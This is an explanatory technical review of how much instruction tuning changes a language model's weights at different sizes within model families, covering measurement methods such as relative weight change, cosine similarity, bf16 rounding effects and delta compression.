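# How much instruction tuning changes a language model at different sizes of the same family

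## Base models, chat models and the question of size

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually build one in two steps. In pretraining, they train the network to predict each next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, they train the base model further to follow requests and answer questions, then release it as a chat model (some developers label it "instruct" or "it"). Many developers publish both models at several sizes, so anyone with enough computer memory can load a base model and its chat model and compare them number by number. Drift means the difference between the two models' weights, internal activations or predictions.

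### From base model to chat model

A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model asked a question tends to repeat it, invent further questions, add background to it, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

Instruction tuning normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. For Llama 2, Meta stopped collecting after 27,540 human-written examples (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). It trained on them for two passes and computed the error only on the answer tokens, so the model learned to write answers and not prompts. Alibaba used over a million examples for its Qwen2.5 models, also with two passes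 (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024).

Preference tuning usually follows. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers the way the human judges did, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the two have the same architecture and differ only by the fine-tuning on human data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the open OLMo 2 models, describes a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers and needs no reward model.

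Many recent recipes end with more reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check, so that a fixed rule does the scoring instead of the reward model. The steps and their order vary. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's Gemma Team applies SFT, then RLHF, and finally averages the weights of the models from each phase. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers two chat models, one for following instructions and one for long reasoning, each with its own SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Before its own SFT, the instruction model goes through SFT on reasoning examples, which improved its mathematics and code, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

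The amount and kind of training that turn a base model into a chat model differ considerably from one release to the next. The stages of that training also change the weights by very different amounts. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured each stage separately for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and reinforcement learning changed them by under half a percent.

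### Inside the network

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Almost all the models discussed below are transformers, so most of their weights sit in a stack of blocks with the same internal layout. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information flows through this stack in a way that makes drift easier to think about.

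The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in the smallest Gemma 2 model, 4,608 in the largest). The vector then passes through a series of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector into scores for the next token.

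A block has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), and each makes one addition. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a vector x goes through a block like this:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where a token's information comes from. They produce a query and a key for every token, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much the first draws from the second. The value matrix then selects which information to move, and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream at the receiving token's position.

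The MLP part works on each token separately and has three matrices in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2:

MLP(x) = W_down ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector into a longer list, whose entries are called neurons. The layer applies the nonlinear function f to the gate values, multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙), and uses the down matrix to reduce the product to the width of the residual stream.

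Each block has seven matrices: query, key, value, output, gate, up and down. Altaf measured these and left out the embeddings and the output head. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 24 blocks, has 168 such matrices, and the 8-billion-parameter model of the later Qwen3 family has 252.

Every block adds to the same stream, so the output of any part can influence any later part, including parts several blocks away. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this property to trace how models produce particular behaviors. The same property means that a block whose weights hardly changed can still produce very different activations, because an earlier block now gives it different input. Weight drift and activation drift may therefore be largest in different parts of the network.

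### What the sizes in a family have in common

A model family is a set of models that a developer releases under one name, with the same basic design but different sizes. Llama 2 comes in 7B, 13B and 70B, each as a base model and a chat model. Meta also trained a 34B version but held it back because it didn't have enough time to test the model's safety. Qwen2.5 has seven openly available sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, and Gemma 2 comes in 2B, 9B and 27B.

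Larger models in a family tend to have wider vectors and more blocks, but depth does not always increase with size. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 blocks, Qwen2.5-7B has 28, and Qwen2.5-72B has 80. Block 20 is more than two-thirds of the way through the 7B model but only about a quarter of the way through the 72B model, so comparisons across sizes often use relative depth.

Few model families come close to being an experiment in which only size varies. The Gemma Team trained its 27B model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, but trained the 9B and 2B models on 8 trillion and 2 trillion by distillation, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a larger one. The Llama 2 base models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the training of the chat models differed, since the smaller ones learned from answers that the 70B chat model had generated. In OLMo 2, the 1B and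 32B models use a slightly different SFT dataset from the 7B and 13B models. Qwen2.5 appears more uniform, as its developers give a single set of SFT and DPO settings for the whole family.

Treating the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 and the 8B model of Llama 3.1 as a size series can mislead, because they differ in how they were made as well as in size. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the two small base models by pruning the 8B one, which means removing parts of its network, and then trained them further with the 8B and 70B models as teachers. If instruction tuning changes the small models unusually much or little, their size is only one possible explanation.

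Researchers need to check that a chat model was trained from the base model it is paired with. Altaf compared the two sets of weights in each pair by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The seven ordinary pairs from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families all scored at least 0.99. The public SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B scored 0.00 against the main release of its supposed base model, so the two do not share a random starting point. Using that pair would have attributed a large change in the weights to instruction tuning that it did not cause. Altaf instead used a checkpoint from late in the base model's training, which scored 0.995.

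### Two questions about drift

Does drift shrink consistently as the models in a family grow? Is it mostly in the early, middle or late blocks, and in attention or the MLP?

Limited evidence suggests that a model's size affects how much instruction tuning changes it. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) measured eight pairs between 0.5B and 8B and found a clearly larger change in the smallest Qwen2.5 model than in the 3B and 7B ones. Wang warns that architecture and data also vary with size in this sample, and that only controlled studies could separate their effects. Wang stopped at 8B because a 70B model needs datacenter hardware, and Altaf's thirteen released pairs also stop there. This leaves out the upper half of most families, where a trend with size would matter most.

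The answers matter because people often read small drift as a sign that instruction tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining. The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after getting good results from SFT on only 1,000 examples. It holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to answer in. Lin and colleagues found direct support in the predictions of Llama 2 7B. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts, then checked which token the base model ranked first at each position, given the same preceding text. The base model's top-ranked token matched the chat model's choice at 77.7% of positions. The tokens that changed most largely concerned style and safety, such as "However" or the start of an apology, while the facts in the answers mostly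 came at positions where the two models agreed.

If that reading is right and drift also shrinks with size, a large base model would need less alteration than a small one to become an assistant, and more of what a large chat model does would come from pretraining. A change confined to the last few blocks would fit an explanation based on style more easily than one spread through the whole network, though it would not prove it. How well a base model and its chat model can share memory also depends on how much drift each block has. Wang built a loader that keeps a single copy of the blocks that are nearly identical in both, and it saved between 18% and 48% of GPU memory when both models were loaded.

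The inference from "small" to "superficial" depends heavily on what one measures, however. Three measures dominate the literature:

- Relative weight change is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights, divided by the size of the base weights.
- Hidden-state drift is the difference between the vectors in the two residual streams when both models read the same text.
- Token-distribution shift is the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the next token in the same context.

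The size of a weight change does not determine its effect. Altaf tested Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The base model solved 59.5% of the problems and the chat model 64.5%. Altaf then replaced the real update with random numbers added to each matrix of the base model, scaled so that the total change was the same size. Accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%. The chat model and the randomly altered model are equally far from the base model by relative weight change, so a small value on that measure cannot by itself show that tuning did little.

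Wang showed that an MLP's weights can change greatly without changing its output. Its neurons can be shuffled freely, provided that the rows of the gate and up matrices and the columns of the down matrix are all reordered in the same way. Wang did this to the 8,960 neurons in one block of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. The block's output stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the chat model dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. Judged by its weights alone, the shuffled block looks like part of an unrelated network. Real pairs of base and chat models keep a cosine similarity near 1, so instruction tuning evidently does not shuffle neurons in this way. We can learn what tuning did by subtracting one model's weights from the other's only because the neurons stay in the same order.

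## How weight change is measured

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat model gives a difference for every weight. Researchers reduce these hundreds of millions of differences to a single number in several ways, and the results for the same pair of models can differ by a factor of two or more.

### Relative weight change and cosine

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix: square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. Relative weight change, written e here, is the norm of the difference divided by the norm of the base weights:

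e = ‖W_chat − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

The cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

cos = ⟨W_base, W_chat⟩ / (‖W_base‖ × ‖W_chat‖)

The angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add up the products.

Suppose a base matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which gives it a norm of 5. Tuning changes the rows to (1.4, 1.8) and (2.2, 3.9). The differences are 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, and their norm is 0.5, so e is 0.5 / 5, or 10%. The products of matching entries add up to 25, and the new matrix has a norm of about 5.025, so the cosine is 25 / (5 × 5.025), or about 0.995. If tuning had multiplied every entry by 1.1 instead, e would still be 10%, but the cosine would be exactly 1.

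The cosine therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, but the size sets a floor. Scale both matrices so that the base norm is 1, and call the chat norm c. Expanding the squared difference gives e² = 1 + c² − 2c·cos, which rearranges to:

cos = ½ × [ c + (1 − e²)/c ]

When e is below 1, both terms in the bracket are positive. The average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, and here the product is 1 − e². So:

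cos ≥ √(1 − e²)

A change of up to 14.1% leaves the cosine at 0.99 or higher, whatever its direction, and a change of up to 4.5% leaves it at 0.999 or higher. A 1% change lowers it by at most 0.00005.

A cosine similarity above 0.99 can cover very different amounts of tuning. Wang reports it for all eight pairs in the study, and their mean relative change ranges from 0.6% to 15.6%. A change slightly above 14.1% can still have a cosine above 0.99 if some of it is plain scaling. Even a cutoff of 0.999 does not separate Mistral 7B, which changed by 0.6%, from Llama 3.1 8B, which changed by 4.5%. Relative weight change is much more useful than cosine similarity for comparing sizes within a family.

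### One number from many matrices

Altaf and Wang both measured Qwen2.5-0.5B against its chat model. Altaf got 7.8% and Wang got 4.5%.

The results most likely differ because Altaf and Wang averaged over different sets of weights. Altaf averaged the relative changes of the seven attention and MLP matrices in every block. Wang averaged over every tensor (separately stored array of weights) in a block, including short vectors. A Qwen2.5 block has twelve tensors: the seven matrices, three bias vectors that the model adds to the queries, keys and values, and two normalization vectors that rescale the input to the attention and MLP parts. A plain average counts each tensor equally, so a normalization vector with 896 numbers has as much influence as a gate matrix with 4.4 million.

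If tuning hardly changed the five vectors, Wang's average should be about seven-twelfths of Altaf's 7.8%, or 4.5%. This is an inference, because neither author lists the vectors' changes for this pair. It is consistent with Wang's finding that only two tensors in the larger Qwen2.5-7B were identical before and after tuning, both of them bias vectors.

The dilution also varies between families. Vectors make up five of the twelve tensors in a Qwen2.5 block, four of eleven in Gemma 2 and two of nine in Llama 3.1. If a Llama model's matrices changed by 7.8% and its vectors did not change, the same method would give 6.1% instead of 4.5%. Comparisons between sizes of one family don't have this problem, because every block has the same list of tensors.

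Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, pool the seven matrix types across all layers and compute a single ratio, as if they were one large matrix, instead of averaging separate ratios. Pooling gives more influence to matrices with large norms. Suppose a model has two matrices, with norms of 10 and 1, and the change to each has a norm of 0.1. The separate changes are 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%, but the pooled change is only 1.4%. Both methods are valid, but their results are not comparable in the same table.

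Averaging over different tensors cannot explain every gap between Altaf's and Wang's figures. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a programming model that Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-1.5B much further, Altaf reports a change of 92% and Wang about 36%. The difference in averaging would lower Altaf's figure only to seven-twelfths of 92%, or 54%. The denominator may explain part of the remaining gap, since Wang does not seem to have used the same one throughout.

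Wang's stated formula divides the norm of the weight difference by the base model's norm, but the reported ratios appear to divide it by the sum of both models' norms. In a control described below, Wang reordered the attention heads in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and reports a cosine of 0.13 and a ratio of 0.65. Reordering doesn't change a matrix's norm, so at that cosine the difference is √(2 × 0.87), or 1.32, times the base norm. The stated formula should therefore give about 1.32, while dividing by the sum gives 0.66, close to the reported value. The same calculation fits the two other models in the control. Wang also calls the ratio "symmetric", which is consistent with dividing by the sum, since that treats both models alike. For small changes, dividing by the sum gives about half the value of the stated formula.

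Wang's tables are inconsistent in other places too. The mean change for Mistral 7B is 0.6% in the main table but 1.6% in an appendix table that is supposed to repeat the same quantity. The appendix values are lower for Qwen2.5-3B (0.7% instead of 1.1%) and Llama 3.2 1B (12.2% instead of 15.6%). No single change of formula would raise one value and lower the others, and Mistral 7B changes less than Qwen2.5-3B in the main table but more in the appendix. Wang's numbers are safest for comparisons within the main table and should not be compared with numbers from other papers.

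A fourth method divides the change in each weight by that weight's own size and averages the results. This average can differ greatly from the relative weight change because many weights are close to zero, and dividing by them can give very large ratios. In the worked example, the four ratios are 40%, 10%, 10% and 2.5%, which average to 16%. If the base entry 1 is replaced with 0.01 and the four differences stay the same, the relative weight change rises only from 10% to 10.2%, but the average of the ratios rises to about 1,000%.

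Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) used this average in *TopoTuner* on models they fine-tuned for single tasks. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the school math problems of GSM8K, its mean ratio was 26%, although only 27.5% of the weights had changed by more than their threshold of one millionth. With LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and adds them to the original weights, Mistral 7B reached a mean ratio of 37% with 18.5% of its weights changed. Taken literally, the Mistral figures mean that the changed weights moved by about twice their own size on average. But the paper describes the individual movements as small, so near-zero weights are probably inflating the average. A mean ratio of 26% is therefore not comparable to a relative weight change of 26%.

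### What rounding hides

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near a weight w, neighbouring bf16 values lie between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart, and the computer must round each updated weight to one of these values. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, works out the consequences for robot-control models, which use the same format. Rounding always erases updates smaller than |w|/512, and it erases updates of up to |w|/256 for some weights. For example, an update of 0.00001 cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004, and the updates in a single fine-tuning step are often smaller than 0.00001.

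The standard remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a more precise 32-bit format. The training program adds every update to the master copy and rounds only the copy it computes with, so small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the rounded copy. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), a drifting weight in Qwen3-1.7B needed roughly 50 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning to cross a rounding boundary, and fewer than 1% of the rounded weights changed in any one step.

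Without a master copy, small updates are permanently lost. Singh checked such runs every 100 steps and found each time that rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights. In Altaf's first runs fine-tuning small language models with bf16 weights, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured "update" was a product of rounding. When Altaf repeated the runs with fp32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

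Outsiders cannot see how a developer trained a released model, but they can count how many weights are exactly equal in the base and chat models. Altaf did this for the released pairs:

| Update | Relative weight change | Weights exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to chat | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to chat | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference tuning stage | 0.4% | 38.8% |
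| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 0.3% | 51.6% |

In the other five ordinary pairs of base and chat models, 1.5% to 3.1% of the weights are the same in both, so rounding hardly matters. It has a large effect on the two late OLMo stages, because rounding to bf16 can shift a weight by up to 1/256 of its value, or 0.4%, which is as large as the whole measured change. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from those two updates.

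Finding exactly the same value before and after training is also poor evidence that a weight received no updates. During reinforcement learning, about 99% of parameters receive a nonzero gradient at every step, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), but most of the resulting updates are lost to rounding in bf16. How many updates change the stored weights depends mainly on the learning rate, which is normally lower in reinforcement learning than in SFT.

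The same pattern appears in finished models. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 0.6% to 18.8% of weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They do not think rounding fully explains it, because different reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model tend to change the same regions of its weight matrices. But a count of unchanged weights also depends on the learning rate and the number format, so it does not isolate that tendency.

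A fixed threshold for counting changed weights, such as the one millionth that Erol and colleagues used, treats large and small weights differently. For a weight of 0.01, it is far less than one bf16 step. For a weight of 0.00001, it is about seventeen steps, so a real change can go uncounted. Zhu and colleagues instead call two weights equal if they differ by no more than a thousandth of the larger one. In bf16, only weights with identical stored values meet this test.

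### Why the entries line up

Tuning keeps the neurons in the same order because it starts from an exact copy of the base model and changes every weight in small steps. Neuron 500 of the base model is still neuron 500 afterwards, with slightly different weights. If two networks start from different random weights, their neurons don't correspond in this way, even if both networks learn the same task.

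Reordering attention heads, like reordering the neurons in Wang's shuffled MLP, changes the cosine of the weights but not what the block computes. Heads are groups within the attention matrices that work in parallel, and their order does not matter as long as it is consistent across all four matrices. When Wang reordered the heads in one block each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine of the attention weights fell from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

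A subtler problem is that rescaling weights can change these measures without changing what the block computes. The block normalizes the residual stream vector and multiplies each entry by a learned weight before passing it to attention. Doubling one of those weights and halving the matching column in the query, key and value matrices leaves the output unchanged. Wang rescaled the same three blocks this way, using random factors between 0.5 and 2. The cosine stayed fairly high, at 0.94 to 0.97, but the ratio measuring the size of the change rose by a factor of 7 to 23. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 0.4% to 8.6%.

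Wang reports both cosine and relative change for this reason. The high cosines of real pairs would not rule out some rescaling.

### Finding the true parent

All of these measures are valid only if the chat model came from the base model it is compared with, which was not true of the mismatched OLMo 2 1B pair. The cosine similarity between that pair's weights was 0.00, which would mean a relative weight change of about 141% if their norms were equal.

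The developers ran the last phase of pretraining three times and published the checkpoints as side branches. Altaf used the end of the third run as the parent instead of the main release, and its cosine is 0.995. The first two runs, which the developers describe as exploratory, reach 0.991. By the bound above, these cosines correspond to changes of about 10% and 13%, so using one of the first two runs would have made the effect of SFT appear roughly a third larger. The model's documentation does not explain why the main release is unrelated, and Altaf did not confirm the cause with the developers.

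Two related models can still have a low cosine. Alibaba's code and math models descend from Qwen2.5 base models, but Altaf measured cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 between them and their bases, because they went through so much more training. Someone could also shuffle a model's neurons to hide its origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests for such cases. One test matches the activations of two models instead of their raw weights, so it still works after shuffling. It can also identify which parts of one model came from another, and it recovered how Meta had pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B.

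A high cosine does not prove that one model is the direct parent of the other. Qi and colleagues compared two reasoning models, one trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, against Qwen3-14B, which is the chat model (the base model is Qwen3-14B-Base). They found that the weights differed by about 8% in both cases and that the two updates were nearly identical in size and direction. Four of their five other reinforcement learning runs that started directly from a pretrained model changed the weights by 0.5% or less.

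Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point of the same reinforcement learning model, and found that 68% of the model's weights are exactly equal to the base's. Altaf found that only 2% of weights are equal between Qwen3-8B and its base. The 68% share is hard to explain unless Qwen3-14B-Base is the true parent. If it is, the 8% change that Qi and colleagues measured is mostly the distance between Alibaba's chat model and its base model, which would also explain why the two updates looked so alike. A cosine check would not have revealed the error, since a change of 8% still leaves the cosine above 0.996.

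## How much the weights change at each model size

In every family with values at more than one size, the smallest model has the largest relative weight change. But the decrease with size is clearest among models below 3B, and there are very few values above 8B.

| Family | Source | Method | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Altaf | average over matrices | 135M: 8.1%; 360M: 7.6%; 1.7B: 6.2% |
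| Qwen2.5 | Altaf | average over matrices | 0.5B: 7.8%; 1.5B: 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wang | average over all tensors | 0.5B: 4.5%; 3B: 1.1%; 7B: 1.5%; 14B, 32B and 72B: no value found |
| Qwen3 | Altaf | average over matrices | 0.6B: 12.7%; 8B: 8.4% |
| Qwen3 | Qi and colleagues | matrices pooled | 8B: 8.1%; 14B: 8.25% (both inferred) |
| OLMo 2, SFT only | Altaf | average over matrices | 1B: 9.8% |
| OLMo 2, SFT only | Qi and colleagues | matrices pooled | 7B: 7.3% |
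| Llama 2 | Wang | average over all tensors | 7B: 5.2%; 13B and 70B: no value found |
| Llama 3.2 | Wang | average over all tensors | 1B: 15.6%; 3B: 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Wang | average over all tensors | 8B: 4.5%; 70B: no value found |
| Gemma 2 | Wang | average over all tensors | 2B: 4.9%; 9B and 27B: no value found |

The methods give different values for the same pair, so it is safest to compare sizes measured by the same author. The number of weights does not itself affect the result. Quadrupling the number of entries while keeping their typical size the same doubles the norms of both the original matrix and the difference matrix, so the ratio between them does not change.

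### SmolLM2 and OLMo 2

The change in weights varies most smoothly with model size in SmolLM2. The largest SmolLM2 model has about 13 times as many weights as the smallest, and its weights changed about three-quarters as much during instruction tuning. That is an average drop of about 7% each time the model doubles in size.

Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gentle fall in the SmolLM2 series, where the weight change shrinks by 6% and 18% over the two steps between sizes. Altaf ran the same SFT recipe twice on Qwen2.5-0.5B and twice on SmolLM2-360M, with a different random seed and data sample each time, and the size of the weight change differed by only about 1% between runs. A modest difference in recipe between the sizes could still explain the fall.

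In OLMo 2, SFT changed the weights of the 1B model by 9.8% and those of the 7B model by 7.3%, a fall of about 10% per doubling of model size. The two values come from different sources. Qi and colleagues pool the matrices while Altaf averages them, which may explain part of the gap. The mismatched parent that complicates the 1B result is not a problem at 7B, because two unrelated sets of weights would differ by far more than 7.3%.

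The later training stages hardly change the weights at either size. At 7B, the finished chat model's weights differ from the SFT model's by only 0.2%, so the change from base model to chat model must be between 7.1% and 7.5%. The comparison covers only these two sizes, although the OLMo 2 family goes up to 32B.

At 10% per doubling, a model would have to be roughly a hundred times larger for its relative weight change to halve.

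### Qwen2.5

In Qwen2.5, the amount the weights change has one large drop, between the 0.5B model and the larger ones. By Altaf's measure, the 0.5B model changed 6.5 times as much as the 1.5B model. By Wang's measure, the 0.5B model changed about four times as much as the 3B model and three times as much as the 7B model.

Both authors measured the 0.5B model, so we can use it to put their results on one scale. If we set its change to 1, the change is 0.15 for the 1.5B model, 0.24 for the 3B model and 0.33 for the 7B model. The 1.5B model changed least, and the change grows with size from there. This calculation assumes that the two methods' results differ by the same factor at every size, which nobody has checked.

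One other pair of measurements supports this. Before shuffling the attention heads in his control experiment, Wang measured how much the attention weights had changed in block 14 of two 28-block models. The change was 0.37% in the 1.5B model and 0.50% in the 7B model. This is only one block, but the method and the relative depth are the same for both models.

The rise from 3B to 7B is small, and the ranges for individual blocks largely overlap, at about 1% to 2% in both models. Wang's appendix gives the 3B model a lower average than the main table does, which would make the rise steeper.

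The whole downward trend in Qwen2.5 therefore depends on its smallest model, whose weight change is also spread over unusually many directions. Altaf measured this with the stable rank of each weight difference, which is low when a few directions account for most of the change. As a share of its maximum possible value, the average stable rank was 0.280 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The other six ordinary pairs of base and chat models ranged from 0.039 to 0.124, and Altaf's own SFT of the same 0.5B base model gave 0.097. Altaf has no explanation for the difference. Whatever spread out the released update may also have made it large. If so, the drop after 0.5B would be weak evidence about the effect of model size in general.

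### Llama and Gemma

The weight change falls most steeply with model size in Llama 3, from 15.6% at 1B to 11.0% at 3B and 4.5% at 8B. But the 8B model is from the earlier 3.1 release, and Meta made the 1B and 3B base models by pruning it.

The clearest drop in weight change is between the 3B and 8B models, which come from different releases. Every block of the 3B model changed by at least 10%, while no block of the 8B model changed by more than about 5%. The drop from 1B to 3B, within one release, is less certain because Wang's appendix gives a lower value for the 1B model that would put it only slightly above the 3B model.

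Llama 2 and Gemma 2 were each measured at only one size, so neither can show a trend. Comparisons across families show that a model's size predicts little about how much its weights change. Gemma 2 2B changed by 4.9%, less than half as much as Llama 3.2 3B and about as much as Llama 3.1 8B. By Altaf's measure, SmolLM2 1.7B changed five times as much as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences in training recipe are an obvious possible explanation for such gaps.

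### Qwen3, with a probable value at 14B

Altaf's value for Qwen3 is a third lower at 8B than at 0.6B, a drop of about 10% per doubling in model size, similar to OLMo 2's. Qi and colleagues report two more measurements that probably extend the series to 14B, although they present them as something else.

Qi and colleagues list six models that developers trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. Four changed by 0.1% to 0.5%. The other two are Qwen3 models. The 8B web research agent changed by 8.1%, and the 14B reasoning model discussed earlier changed by 8.25%.

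At 14B, Qi and colleagues probably measured the change in weights from Alibaba's chat model when the tuned model had actually been trained from the base model, so the 8.25% is mostly the difference between Alibaba's chat and base models.

Qi and colleagues measured an 8.1% difference between the 8B agent and Qwen3-8B-Base, but the agent's developers may have started from the finished chat model, Qwen3-8B. The 8.1% would then include all of Alibaba's instruction tuning as well as the short reinforcement learning run. Altaf measured a similar difference, 8.4%, between Qwen3-8B and its base.

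The singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of its main directions, also support this reading. For each matrix, Qi and colleagues divided the largest shift in any singular value by the matrix's largest singular value. This ratio averaged 0.01% to 0.02% for the four ordinary runs but 1.29% for both Qwen3 models. Two unrelated reinforcement learning projects would be unlikely to produce the same unusual shift, but two comparisons that both include Alibaba's own tuning easily could.

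This is still an inference. Comparing the 8B agent's weights with those of the Qwen3-8B chat model would test it directly, and a difference below 1% would confirm it.

The ordinary runs moved the weights by at most 0.5%, so if the inference is right, runs of that size could have shifted these two distances by at most half a percentage point in either direction. The change from base model to chat model would then be between 7.6% and 8.6% at 8B, and between 7.75% and 8.75% at 14B. These ranges overlap almost completely, so there is no clear fall from 8B to 14B.

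Only three comparisons in the table start at 3B or above. The weight change rises slightly from 3B to 7B in Qwen2.5, appears flat from 8B to 14B in Qwen3, and falls from 3B to 8B in Llama, though the two Llama models come from different releases. Every other fall starts from a model of 1B or smaller.

### What compression can and cannot show

Some researchers have worked with the weight differences of much larger models, usually to save memory, but have not reported how large those differences are. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one base model can store the base once, plus a compressed difference for each version. If the differences of larger models were easier to compress, that might suggest tuning changed those models less.

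The best evidence by size comes from Liu, Xiao and colleagues, in *BitDelta* (2024), who compressed the differences of all three Llama 2 chat models. For each weight, they keep only whether it went up or down, which takes one bit. Every weight in a matrix then moves by the same amount, α:

Δ̂ = α × sign(Δ), where α is the average of |Δ| over the matrix

Here Δ is the true difference and Δ̂ is its compressed version. The second stage trains the α values for 200 steps, with the signs fixed, so that the compressed model's output scores match those of the original chat model.

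The table below has results on two tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench grades multi-turn conversations.

| Llama 2 model | TruthfulQA: base | Chat | 1-bit | 1-bit, calibrated | MT-Bench: chat | 1-bit | 1-bit, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.0 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 45.0 | 6.56 | 6.31 | 6.47 |
| 13B | 36.9 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 6.98 | 7.06 | 6.95 |
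| 70B | 44.8 | 52.8 | 41.6 | 51.4 | 7.12 | 6.85 | 7.06 |

One bit per weight is enough to keep most of the effect of tuning at all three sizes, but compression did not work better on the larger models. Before calibration, the 13B model kept about two-thirds of its TruthfulQA gain over the base model and the 7B model kept about one-third, while the 70B model scored below its base. After calibration, the 7B and 13B models kept 93% to 94% of the gain and the 70B model kept 82%. The MT-Bench losses show no trend with size either.

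The compression factor rises from 10.9 at 7B to 15.4 at 70B because Liu and colleagues leave the embeddings and output head uncompressed, and these make up about 4% of the weights at 7B but less than 1% at 70B. The rise has nothing to do with tuning, since going from 16 bits to one saves the same amount per compressed weight at every size.

Even a clear trend in the scores would be only indirect evidence about the size of the weight change. The error of one-bit compression, relative to the difference itself, is:

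‖Δ − Δ̂‖² / ‖Δ‖² = 1 − (average of |Δ|)² / (average of Δ²)

Multiplying every entry of Δ by ten leaves the right-hand side unchanged, because the formula depends on how evenly the change is spread over the weights, not on its size. If the entries follow a bell curve, the right-hand side is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, so the error is about 60% as large as the change itself. The compressed models can evidently do well with a very inaccurate copy of the change, which suggests that much of its detail is unnecessary but doesn't show that the change was small.

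Compressibility also depends heavily on the method. Liu and colleagues tried a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest directions of each difference, on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 128 directions, which takes about as much memory as the one-bit version, the calibrated model solved 11.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 20.2% for the one-bit version and 22.7% for the original chat model. Delta-CoMe, another compression method, gives more bits to the strongest directions but keeps the rest. Altaf notes that its developers also found plain low-rank truncation harmful.

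Wang tested storing the weight difference in low-rank form at three sizes of Qwen2.5, requiring the approximation to be within 5% of the true difference. On average, the low-rank form took more space than the uncompressed block: 1.22 times as much at 0.5B, 1.18 times at 3B and 1.20 times at 7B. Compressibility is therefore almost the same across these models, although their relative weight change differs by a factor of four.

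Randomly dropping entries is a somewhat better guide to the size of the change. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DARE, a method that drops some entries of the difference and scales up the rest. If it drops half of them and doubles the others, every entry is wrong by exactly its own size, in a random direction, so the error is as large as the whole difference. If tuning changed the weights by 1%, this adds an error of 1%, which a model may well tolerate.

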